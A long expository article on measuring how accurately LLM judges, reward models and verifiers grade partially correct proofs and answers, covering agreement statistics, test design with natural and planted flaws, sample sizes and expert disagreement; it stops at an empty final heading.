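# How well automated graders judge partially correct work

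## What automated graders do and what counts as partially correct

Automated grading uses software to assign a score or verdict to work such as a student's answer, a mathematical proof or another program's output. The simplest graders compare a final answer with a key. Developers now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can read work that has no single correct wording. Much of that work is partially correct, and its grade depends on how much the flaw matters.

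Here is a short proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. Suppose the claim holds for $k$, so that $1+3+\dots+(2k-1)=k^2$. The next odd number is $2k+1$, and adding it gives $k^2+2k+1=(k+1)^2$. So the claim holds for $k+1$, and therefore for every $n$.

The algebra is right and the claim is true, but the proof never checks the base case, $n=1$, so the chain of implications has no starting point. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, a guide to writing marking schemes for a mathematical olympiad, gives a forgotten base case as an example of an omission that might lower an otherwise complete solution's score from 7/7 to 6/7. A teacher could reasonably take off more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) describes a seven-item marking scheme for induction proofs in which identifying the base case and proving it are separate items, so the same proof would lose two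 of the seven.

An automated grader could go wrong by overlooking the gap and giving 7, or by finding it but misjudging how serious it is and giving 2. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a language model with teaching assistants in a proof-based university course. Where the two disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but marked it more harshly than the assistants did, probably because calling an error "major" or "minor" is partly subjective.

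### Kinds of grader

A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It receives the problem and the candidate answer, and often a reference solution (a known correct answer) and a marking scheme (a problem-specific list of what earns and loses points). It returns either a score, usually with a written assessment, or the better of two answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, uses a typical judge prompt. The judge's instructions are to give an integer score from 0 to 7, with equivalent credit when a proof takes a different valid route and "conservative partial credit" when a step is plausible but under-justified.

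The grades a judge is allowed to give limit how accurate it can be. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, instructed judges to answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they could not give the correct grade to any proof that experts scored 4.

A reward model returns a bare number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe: collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as better, and train the model so that its numbers predict the choice. If $r(x,y)$ is the number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

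$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Adding 10 to both numbers leaves this probability unchanged, so only the difference between them is meaningful. The training pairs record which answer was better but not how many marks each deserved, so training does not define a range of scores that means "half right".

A verifier returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, so it has to push partially correct work to one side. Some verifiers look for a single flaw. One in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) returns "False" when a solution tests a few special values and treats them as proof of a general inequality. (Usage varies: Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, apply the word "verifier" to systems that give grades from 0 to 7, which are judges in the sense above.)

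A step-level reward model, or process reward model, takes a solution divided into steps and scores each one. Grading the whole solution then requires combining the scores, for instance by taking the lowest. Step scores can help locate a mistake, but they are less suited to omissions such as the missing base case above, which has no step of its own to score.

### What the grades are for

The first use of automated graders is to measure models. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, a judge that scores proofs on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Its developers relied on human experts for their main results and offered the judge to others as a reasonable proxy for human grading.

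Automated graders are also used to choose among answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ answers and the grader picks one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs picked by their best judge an average grade of 4.14 out of 7. Proofs picked by a verifier built on the same model averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

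Third, developers use grades in training. They keep only the highly graded answers as training data, or they use the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning. Group-relative reinforcement learning methods compare an answer's grade with the grades of other answers to the same problem.

An error that is harmless in one of these uses can be serious in another. A judge that adds a point to every grade overstates how good a model is but still picks the same best answer, except where the top of the scale caps the grades. Random errors partly cancel in a benchmark average, but they affect selection more because choosing the highest grade favours answers that the grader happened to over-score.

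### Four kinds of partially correct work

Partially correct work earns some but not full credit from expert graders. That covers flaws with little in common.

Incomplete work contains no error but stops before the end, so the grader has to estimate how much of the solution its author completed. In a marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for a 2025 olympiad problem on polynomials, a proof that stops after its second main step can earn at most 3 of 7 points.

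Other work reaches the right result through wrong reasoning. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that checks $n=1,2,3$ and declares the general statement highly probable. Such work may receive very little credit. One of Chen's sample marking schemes gives 0 points for the correct answer alone.

The reverse case is sound reasoning with a slip, such as a lost sign in an otherwise complete solution. The same sample scheme deducts one point for an incorrect final answer, such as one that omits a "±1". A grader that compares only final answers wrongly fails this solution and passes the lucky guess from the previous case.

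The last kind of partially correct work is sound except for one fatal gap. Ma and colleagues describe an o3 proof for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition that relies on an inequality that is false for some of the numbers involved. A model given the reference solution and marking scheme detected the error and gave the proof 1 point. Without them, the same model labeled the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

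A near miss is partially correct work close to full credit, with a flaw that is small or hard to see. The lost sign is a typical example. The Putnam proof only looks like a near miss, because its argument depends on the false inequality. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its expert scale for university-level proofs, where a fundamental logical failure scores 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition scores 0.9. Finer lists, such as the eleven kinds of flaw in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), sort flaws more by type of error than by how much of the argument still holds.

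By olympiad tradition, Chen explains, an essentially solved problem gets 5 to 7 points and an unsolved one 0 to 2, while 3 and 4 are rare, so a 4 out of 7 does not mean that 57% of the proof is correct. The points for each part need not add up to the total. On a two-part problem, each half alone might earn 2 points and both together 7. Other competitions are more generous with partial credit. vEnhance (2024) complains in *Against exploitable rubrics*, a post on Chen's blog, that marking schemes at the International Mathematical Olympiad increasingly add up points for separate pieces. The correct grade for a half-finished proof can therefore depend on the convention.

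### Why the same flaw can cost one point or everything

An exam grade measures the ability of the person who wrote the answer. The blog post describes a 6 as the score for a tiny slip that the contestant could fix, and taking off more points would misrepresent what the contestant can do.

The proof without its base case earns 6 points in an exam, but it doesn't establish a theorem that other people can build on. The same algebra works for the claim that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2+5$, which is false for every $n$. If that formula holds for $k$, adding $2k+1$ gives $(k+1)^2+5$, so it holds for $k+1$. Only the base case distinguishes the true formula from the false one, so the argument proves neither without it. In this example, adding the base case takes one line.

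Anyone who uses a grader has to choose between these standards, usually by setting a pass mark, the lowest score they accept. Grayzel set it at 6 out of 7, and Gonzalez and colleagues at 0.9 out of 1. Both pass marks allow small flaws, which is suitable for comparing models. Someone who wants to add proofs to a library of established results should accept only full marks, and will need a grader that can distinguish a 6 from a 7.

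### Measuring agreement

To test a grader, researchers compare its grades with reference grades, which experts gave to the same work. Here $y_i$ is the reference grade of piece $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the grader's grade, and $n$ is the number of pieces.

Exact agreement is the share of pieces on which the two grades are identical:

$$\text{EA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i=y_i\}.$$

Exact agreement is a strict measure on an eight-point scale. The two experts who graded the human-made test set of Ospanov and colleagues gave the same grade to only 58% of the proofs, though their grades differed by 0.62 points on average.

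Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap in points, whichever way it goes. Mean signed error, or bias, keeps the direction, so a positive value means over-scoring:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i).$$

A grader can have a bias near zero and still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. One of Grayzel's judges, GPT-OSS-120B, had a mean signed error of +0.02 over 400 proofs, but its pass/fail verdicts differed from the experts' on 16% of the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs.

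Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ the share that two unrelated graders would reach given how often each uses each grade, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The correction matters when most work is bad. On Grayzel's 200-proof validation sample, a rule that fails every proof without reading it agrees with the experts 71.5% of the time, and its kappa is 0. For grades on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

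$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{G}{H},\qquad G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,\qquad H=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(\hat y_i-y_k)^2.$$

Here $G$ is the average squared difference between the grader's grade and the reference grade for the same piece. $H$ is the average squared difference when each of the grader's grades is paired with every reference grade, regardless of piece, which is the value expected by chance.

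The intraclass correlation asks how much of the variation in grades comes from real differences between pieces of work and how much from disagreement about the same piece. It has several versions, and a study should state which one it uses. The simplest, for one grader and one set of reference grades, is

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{B-W}{B+W},\qquad B=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-m)^2,\qquad W=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,$$

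where $m_i$ is the average of the two grades for piece $i$ and $m$ is the average of all the grades.

Here is an invented example with six proofs and a pass mark of 6.

| Proof | Reference grade | Grader's grade | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| D | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Exact agreement is 4/6, or 67%. The mean absolute error is 4/6 = 0.67 points and the mean signed error is 2/6 = +0.33. Weighted kappa is 0.91 and the intraclass correlation is 0.92, which most readers would take as signs of an excellent grader, but both are high because of the four easy proofs. On C and D, the only partially correct proofs, exact agreement is zero and the mean absolute error is 2 points. C is a false pass (flawed work that the grader accepts) and D is a false fail. Kappa on the pass/fail decision reflects these two errors.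 It is only 0.33, since observed agreement is 0.67 and chance agreement is 0.5.

### Two claims about the middle of the scale

The idea that graders struggle with partially correct work combines two claims. The first is that the gap between the grader's grade and the reference grade is largest for work of intermediate quality. The second is that errors on that work have worse consequences than errors on other work.

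Testing whether automated graders are least accurate on partially correct work requires expert-graded work at every level of quality, with error measured separately at each level. Not all results so far show error peaking in the middle. When Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs without reference solutions, it over-scored work from 0 to 4, including very weak proofs, but stayed closer to the experts' scores from 5 upwards. That pattern fits the claim that graders are worse on flawed work at least as well as the claim that they are worst in the middle. On short answers, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) found that errors on difficult responses concentrate in the category "partially correct, incomplete". One explanation the paper offers is that graders fall back on this label when the evidence is weak or mixed.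 If so, some of those errors may concern work that belongs in another category. Part of any peak could also be a statistical artefact, because a grader cannot over-score a 7, the top mark, or under-score a 0.

Measuring the harm from grading errors requires looking at the decisions that the grades lead to. Grayzel's strictest rule passed a proof only if three judges all passed it, and it still produced 45 false passes in 1,000 proofs. Experts had given 32 of those 45 a grade of 4 or 5. So many false passes had these grades partly because the restricted scale forced judges to round such proofs to 1 or 6. But with any grader that uses a pass mark of 6, raising a 5 to a 6 changes the decision, even though raising a 1 to a 4 is a larger error and doesn't. A grader could therefore make its largest errors on the worst proofs but do most of its harm on the 5s. Counting false passes doesn't measure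 that harm. Measuring it requires changing the grader and seeing how the final results change, as Ma and colleagues did when they compared the proofs that different graders selected.

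## Designing a test that covers every level of quality

Collections of olympiad proofs contain few 3s and 4s, so measuring a grader's errors at every level requires building the test set deliberately. This means collecting work, grouping it by reference grade, running the grader several times on each piece, and reporting the size and direction of the errors separately for each group.

### The procedure

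The test answers should resemble those the grader will score in use. Each problem should also have answers at several levels of quality. Otherwise the 7s tend to come from easy problems and the 3s from hard ones, and a grader that struggles with hard problems will look as if it struggles with partial credit. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the model they were built from, so if that model wrote all the 7s, the test couldn't show whether the grader was recognising quality or favouring the model's style.

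Experts grade the work next, and the tester draws the same number of pieces from each grade. Experts may have to read dozens of proofs to find one that earns a 4. For mathematics, public collections such as IMO-GradingBench, a set of expert-graded olympiad proofs, reduce this effort. If some grades still have too few pieces, the tester can merge neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4, but should keep grades on opposite sides of the pass mark apart. Real work is not spread evenly across grades, so any overall figure should weight each level by its share of the work the grader will actually receive.

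Repeated runs are necessary because a judge often gives the same piece different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that one in five ratings, and often more, differed from the score that the judge gave most often. If $\mu_i$ is the grader's average score for piece $i$ over many runs and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between runs, the expected squared error is

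$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y_i-y_i)^2\big]=(\mu_i-y_i)^2+\sigma_i^2.$$

Averaging a grader's scores over several runs reduces random error but not consistent bias. If a proof deserves a 5 and gets a 7 on every run, its average will still be 7 after a hundred runs.

A few runs are usually enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty. A second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that gets a true/false question right 40% of the time at normal temperature may get it wrong every time at zero, which removes the variation between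 runs but adds a fixed error to the score.

The test should use the same prompt the grader will use in practice, since small changes to the prompt change the scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the descriptions of the five scores in random order instead of from 1 to 5. On one set of chat answers, this lowered the correlation with the reference scores from 0.73 to 0.61 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but only from 0.77 to 0.75 for GPT-4o.

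For each reference grade, the tester then averages the absolute errors and the signed errors over every run of every piece with that grade. Both averages are needed because a mean absolute error of one point on the 5s could come from a grader that gives every 5 a 6, or from one that gives half of them a 6 and half a 4. With a pass mark of 6, the first grader would pass all of the 5s and the second would pass half. If the grader will score each piece only once in use, the errors should come from single runs, because averaging each piece's scores first would make the grader look more accurate than it will be.

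### Natural and planted flaws

Because middling work is scarce, many testers make their own by planting a flaw in a correct solution. They then know where the flaw is and can compare the grader's scores for the same solution with and without it. Testers can also plant flaws that are rare in natural work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes faults planted in the records of AI agents that carried out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A test on unmodified runs alone could easily have missed this problem, because among 587 such runs that the grader had accepted, a separate rule-based checker found only 9 in which the agent had failed to retrieve a laboratory result it needed.

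The drawback is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. If a test designer changes only $k^2+2k+1$ to $k^2+2k-1$ in the induction proof about odd numbers, the next expression, $(k+1)^2$, no longer follows, so a grader can catch the error by comparing neighbouring expressions. A student who made the same error would probably carry it forward, and the later lines would agree with it.

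Malik and colleagues tested this difference while building RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In the part on factual accuracy, a reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. The researchers compared versions whose inaccurate answers came from models' ordinary output, from models told to make subtle factual errors, or from both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. It was also the smallest, so the final benchmark combines 213 items with natural errors and 269 with deliberate errors. However, two language models decided which answers were inaccurate, and any natural answer they wrongly labelled inaccurate would also make the natural version look harder.

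Scientific papers show a larger gap, though the comparison is less controlled. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that write peer reviews on 257 AI conference papers with planted contradictions and on papers withdrawn by their authors because of a real error. The best system found more than 70% of the contradictions planted in the papers' main claims. In the withdrawn papers, it found 16% of the errors when the review had to match the withdrawal notice exactly and 26% when a similar concern was enough. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, so part of the gap may be due to the subject. Awkward writing may also have made the planted contradictions easier to find, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. For school mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also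 reports a substantial gap between judges' performance on real and on synthetic student solutions.

How hard a planted flaw is to catch also depends heavily on its type. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) paired correct proofs with incorrect ones of five types, 50 pairs of each. The proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Graders scored each proof separately, and a grader judged a pair correctly only if it gave the correct proof a strictly higher score. The table gives the share of pairs judged correctly by Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, and by CompassJudger-14B, a smaller model trained to judge.

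| Type of incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof with one minimal variation | 52% | 42% |
| Long, elaborate proof that fails | 60% | 12% |
| Failed proof with comments that justify it | 68% | 44% |
| Proof with a typical formal mistake | 70% | 16% |
| Python code in place of a Lean proof | 78% | 86% |

The minimal variations are the closest to near misses, since the tester changes only a single name or symbol. To catch the inserted Python, a grader only has to notice the wrong language. CompassJudger-14B would rank above Claude Opus 4.5 on a test made up entirely of inserted Python, but far below it on a test made up of long failed proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the planted errors, so it was partly grading its own work. The choice of model for planting errors can affect the result. *FLAWS* (2025), which inserted errors into scientific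 papers, found that those from GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this may be because easy errors were filtered less strictly for Gemini.

Planted flaws are more informative when the test includes a control. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual mistakes in correct solutions, then showed each judge the altered step and, separately, the original. A flaw counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored zero. The four judges each identified at most about a third of the conceptual mistakes.

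The other precaution is to compare the planted errors with real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for a related problem, teaching models to correct themselves. For multiplication, the researchers found that 95% to 99% of a model's own errors appeared at least once among the planted ones. They also checked whether the same errors were common in both sets. The training still failed, so planted errors are not a full substitute for real ones, even when the two match closely.

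Experts still have to grade solutions with planted flaws, because the tester knows, for example, that a solution lacks its base case but not whether to deduct one point or two. The most defensible design uses natural work to estimate the grader's accuracy at each level of quality and planted flaws to find out which kinds of error the grader overlooks, and keeps the two sets of results separate.

### How many pieces at each level

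Suppose a grader passes 30 of 50 near misses. Its measured false-pass rate is 60%, but another 50 near misses would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of pieces and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

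If a grader passes 30 of 50 near misses, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 46% to 72%, so it might pass slightly less than half of all near misses or nearly three quarters of them. If it passes 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly in small groups. If a grader makes no false passes in 50 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 7%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known accuracy and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

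Comparing two levels requires a larger sample than measuring one. With 50 pieces at each level and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance. In the Lean results, Claude Opus 4.5's gap between minimal variations (52%) and inserted Python (78%) is larger than that, but its gap between minimal variations and long failed proofs (60%) could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 40% and 60%, a tester needs about 97 pieces at each level. Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, can do this calculation.

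Measuring a grader's errors in points takes fewer pieces than measuring its verdicts. If the errors at one quality level have a standard deviation of one point, you can estimate the mean signed error to within about 0.28 points from 50 pieces. That is enough to detect a grader that over-scores 5s by half a point.

### Many solutions to few problems

All these figures assume that cases are independent, but solutions to the same problem are not. A judge that mistakes a false lemma for a true one may accept it in every solution that uses it, so a test with twenty such solutions would mostly count the same mistake twenty times.

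The design effect measures the loss. If each problem supplies $m$ pieces, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's errors on two pieces from the same problem, then the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(m-1).$$

Suppose the 50 near misses come from 10 problems, five from each, and $\rho=0.3$. The design effect is 2.2, so the 50 pieces give about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval around 60% widens from 46–72% to about 40–77%. If each piece came from a different problem, the interval would not widen. Repeated runs on the same piece are even more clearly dependent, so they should never count as extra pieces.

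On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. A tester can account for grouping by calculating the uncertainty through resampling. This involves repeatedly drawing whole problems at random, with all their solutions, and measuring how much the result varies.

Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of problems. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, notes that statisticians commonly want at least 50 groups (here, problems). With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouping left confidence intervals too narrow in small tests, and they favour a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy. With a fixed budget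 for expert grading, it is usually better to grade two solutions to each of 100 problems than twenty solutions to each of ten.

### A grader that is equally noisy everywhere

Even a large, well-balanced test can suggest a weakness that does not exist. Suppose a grader's score is the reference grade plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point at every level. Scores are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 7 and the pass mark is 6, so the grader passes a piece whenever its unrounded score is at least 5.5. A piece with reference grade $g$ therefore passes with probability $1-\Phi(5.5-g)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The table uses this formula.

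| Reference grade | Wrong verdicts | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0.38 | +0.38 |
| 1 | almost none | 0.69 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 31% | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 6.7% | 0.38 | −0.38 |

The grader's scores are equally noisy at every level of quality, but its pass/fail verdicts make it look excellent on poor work and weak on 5s and 6s. An error of half a point is enough to produce a wrong verdict on a 5, while a wrong verdict on a 0 takes an error of five and a half points. If the pass mark moved to 3, the apparent weakness would move to the 2s and 3s.

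The false passes among the 5s would harm anyone who relied on the verdicts. However, the table gives no reason to think that the grader assesses 5s less accurately than 0s, or that training it on more examples of 5s would help. Reducing noise at every level or changing the pass mark might help.

### Other misleading patterns

The last two columns of the table contain a second artefact. The error in points is twice as large in the middle of the scale as at the ends, because the grader can't give scores below 0 or above 7, which removes half of the errors on work that deserves a 0 or a 7. The remaining errors all move scores towards the middle, so the grader seems to under-score excellent work and over-score worthless work even though it favours neither.

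Graders that use only a few of the available scores produce a similar peak. On Grayzel's scale of 0, 1, 6 and 7, even a perfect judge would be two points off on every 3 and 4 and exactly right at both ends. Some judges use only a few scores without being told to. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), language models graded answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In one comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written assessments were coherent legal analyses.

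Judges favour different scores, depending on the judge and the task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes scores bunched near the top of the scale, while *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which judges avoided both extremes. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), scores clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers. A preference for the middle can make a grader look accurate on middling work. For example, a grader that gave every proof a 4 would have no error on proofs that deserve a 4. The tester should therefore count how often the grader uses each score before interpreting its errors.

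Using few distinct scores also produces many ties, and the rule for ties can change the result. When Malik and colleagues had judges rate four answers separately from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same rating, and the benchmark awards partial credit for a tie at the top. A grader that rated everything equally would score 25% under that rule, the same as guessing, but zero under the strict rule of Ulusan and colleagues. Some of the lost detail may be recoverable from the probabilities that a judge assigns to each score. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends averaging the scores, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.2.

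Sorting the results by the grader's score instead of the reference grade can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the equally noisy grader scores 1,000 proofs with an olympiad-like distribution: 400 deserve a 0, 200 a 1, 100 a 2, 20 a 3, 20 a 4, 60 a 5, 80 a 6 and 120 a 7. Proofs that deserve a 7 are scored 0.38 points too low on average, but proofs that receive a 7 are scored 0.30 points too high on average, because some of them deserve only a 5 or 6. The effect is larger in the middle, where about 40 proofs receive a 4 and only about 8 of them deserve it, mainly because true 4s are so rare. Sorting by the grader's score is right for someone who has only that score and must decide whether to trust it, but comparing accuracy across levels of quality requires sorting by reference grade. For the same reason, testers should not use the grader under test to select the middling work.

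Finally, a correlation over the whole set can hide poor grading at one level of quality, as weighted kappa did in the earlier example with six proofs. If a grader is exactly right on 40 proofs worth 0 and 40 worth 7, but gives a 7 to all 20 proofs worth 5, its grades still have a correlation of 0.97 with the reference grades.

### A check for a real weakness

A simple comparison avoids most of these effects. It measures the share of pieces that the grader scores at least one point too high at each reference grade from 0 to 6, and the share that it scores at least one point too low at each grade from 1 to 7. The grader can make the relevant error at every grade included, and the pass mark doesn't affect either share. If the noise is the same at every level, each share is constant across levels, even if the grader is also uniformly generous. For the grader in the table, both shares are 31%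 at every level. A grader that pulls scores towards the middle would have a high share of upward errors at the lowest grades and a high share of downward errors at the highest.

This comparison fails if the grader never uses some scores. The tester can then simulate the effect of the missing scores by adding the same noise to every reference grade, moving each result to the nearest score the grader uses, and recalculating the shares. A peak that also appears in the simulation may come from the missing scores, and the first remedy to try is a finer output scale. A peak well above the simulated one suggests that the grader judges work at that level less well. Neither the original comparison nor the simulation can correct for errors in the reference grades, which may also be most common in the middle of the scale.

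Suppose the 50 near misses from the earlier example all had a reference grade of 5, so the 30 false passes are also 30 scores at least a point too high. If the grader also gave scores that were too high to 29 of 50 solutions with a reference grade of 1, it is generous at both levels, and lowering all its scores might be enough. If it over-scored only 15 of those 50, the difference between the two levels is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 49, which would be evidence of a real weakness on 5s. If each group of 50 came from only 10 problems, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed above, the interval would widen to roughly 2 to 58 points, and a careful tester would collect solutions to more problems before relying on the result.

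## Setting the correct grade when experts disagree

Every measure so far treats the reference grade as correct. But if one expert gives a proof a 4 and another gives it a 6, an automated grader that gives it a 6 is either two points off or exactly right, depending on which expert supplied the reference grade. A tester needs to know how closely experts agree about partially correct work, and how much of their disagreement comes from oversights.

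### Wrong grades and defensible grades

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has had to address how to set the correct mark when examiners disagree, because students can challenge their marks. Its *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, which covers the A-level exams taken at the end of school, says that two trained examiners will often give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake. It defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" under the marking scheme. Someone reviewing a mark first looks for administrative errors, such as an unmarked answer, and then asks whether the question has a single right mark. If the question calls for judgement, the reviewer changes the mark only if the examiner broke a rule or judged unreasonably, not just because the reviewer prefers a different mark.

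By this standard, a piece of partially correct work can have several correct grades, and a grader is wrong only when its grade falls outside that range. For the induction proof without its base case, 5 and 6 are both defensible until a marking scheme specifies how many points to deduct, but a 7 is not, because giving it would mean overlooking the missing base case.

Ofqual's researchers have also studied why examiners disagree. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues asked groups of experienced examiners to discuss 64 biology answers and 56 English answers, chosen mainly because they had received different marks. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into two kinds of error and two kinds of legitimate uncertainty, and some answers had more than one cause.

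| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Error: breaking the marking rules | 21 | 15 |
| Error: lapse of attention | 23 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about what the student meant | 51 | 35 |
| Uncertainty about what the marking scheme requires | 15 | 48 |

One student wrote that the blood, instead of the blood vessels, "vasoconstricts". An inattentive examiner scanning for the keyword would wrongly award the mark. Another student wrote that glycogen levels would be lower "for the healthy man". Adding "than" before "for" reverses the meaning and makes the answer correct, and between them, examiners gave this response every possible mark. A third student listed two correct and two incorrect features of fungal cells. The marking scheme did not specify whether incorrect features cancel correct ones, so some examiners gave 2 marks and others gave 1.

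The answers came from exam papers whose marks had already been challenged, so the proportions do not apply to ordinary work. The categories are still useful because each needs a different remedy. Rereading can correct a lapse of attention, and a new rule can settle how to grade answers that add incorrect material. If the wording is ambiguous, more careful reading may not help, and the tester may have to accept more than one grade.

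### Four instructors and GPT-4o

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) measured expert agreement separately for clear and middling work. They collected 20 handwritten exam responses to a three-part physics problem about a thrown stone. Four instructors who had taught the course wrote the rubrics together, practised on other responses and then scored the 20 independently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, scored the same pages.

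The study had two rounds, each with ten different responses. In the first, raters used a holistic rubric, giving each of six skills 0 to 3 points based on the whole response. In the second, they used a checklist that awarded points for specific steps in each part of the problem. The researchers also varied GPT-4o's prompt in the second round. Some prompts contained only the rubric and instructions, while others added one full-credit response with the instructors' scores. They ran each prompt four times at each of four temperatures.

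The table gives the intraclass correlations for "extreme" responses, which had very high or very low totals, and for middling ones. Where GPT-4o is included, it counts as a fifth rater alongside the instructors. The ranges cover GPT-4o's four temperature settings.

| Rubric and raters | Extreme responses | Middling responses |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic, instructors only | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Holistic, with GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.30 |
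| Checklist, instructors only | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Checklist, with GPT-4o, no example | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Checklist, with GPT-4o, one full-credit example | 0.86 to 0.90 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that partial credit is the main source of unstable scores for both people and the model. They find that the rubric affects reliability most, followed by the prompt, and that temperature matters little. The first group of middling responses contained only three, with scores close together, so it is weak evidence that the instructors barely agreed about such work before they had a checklist.

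### What a narrow range does to the statistic

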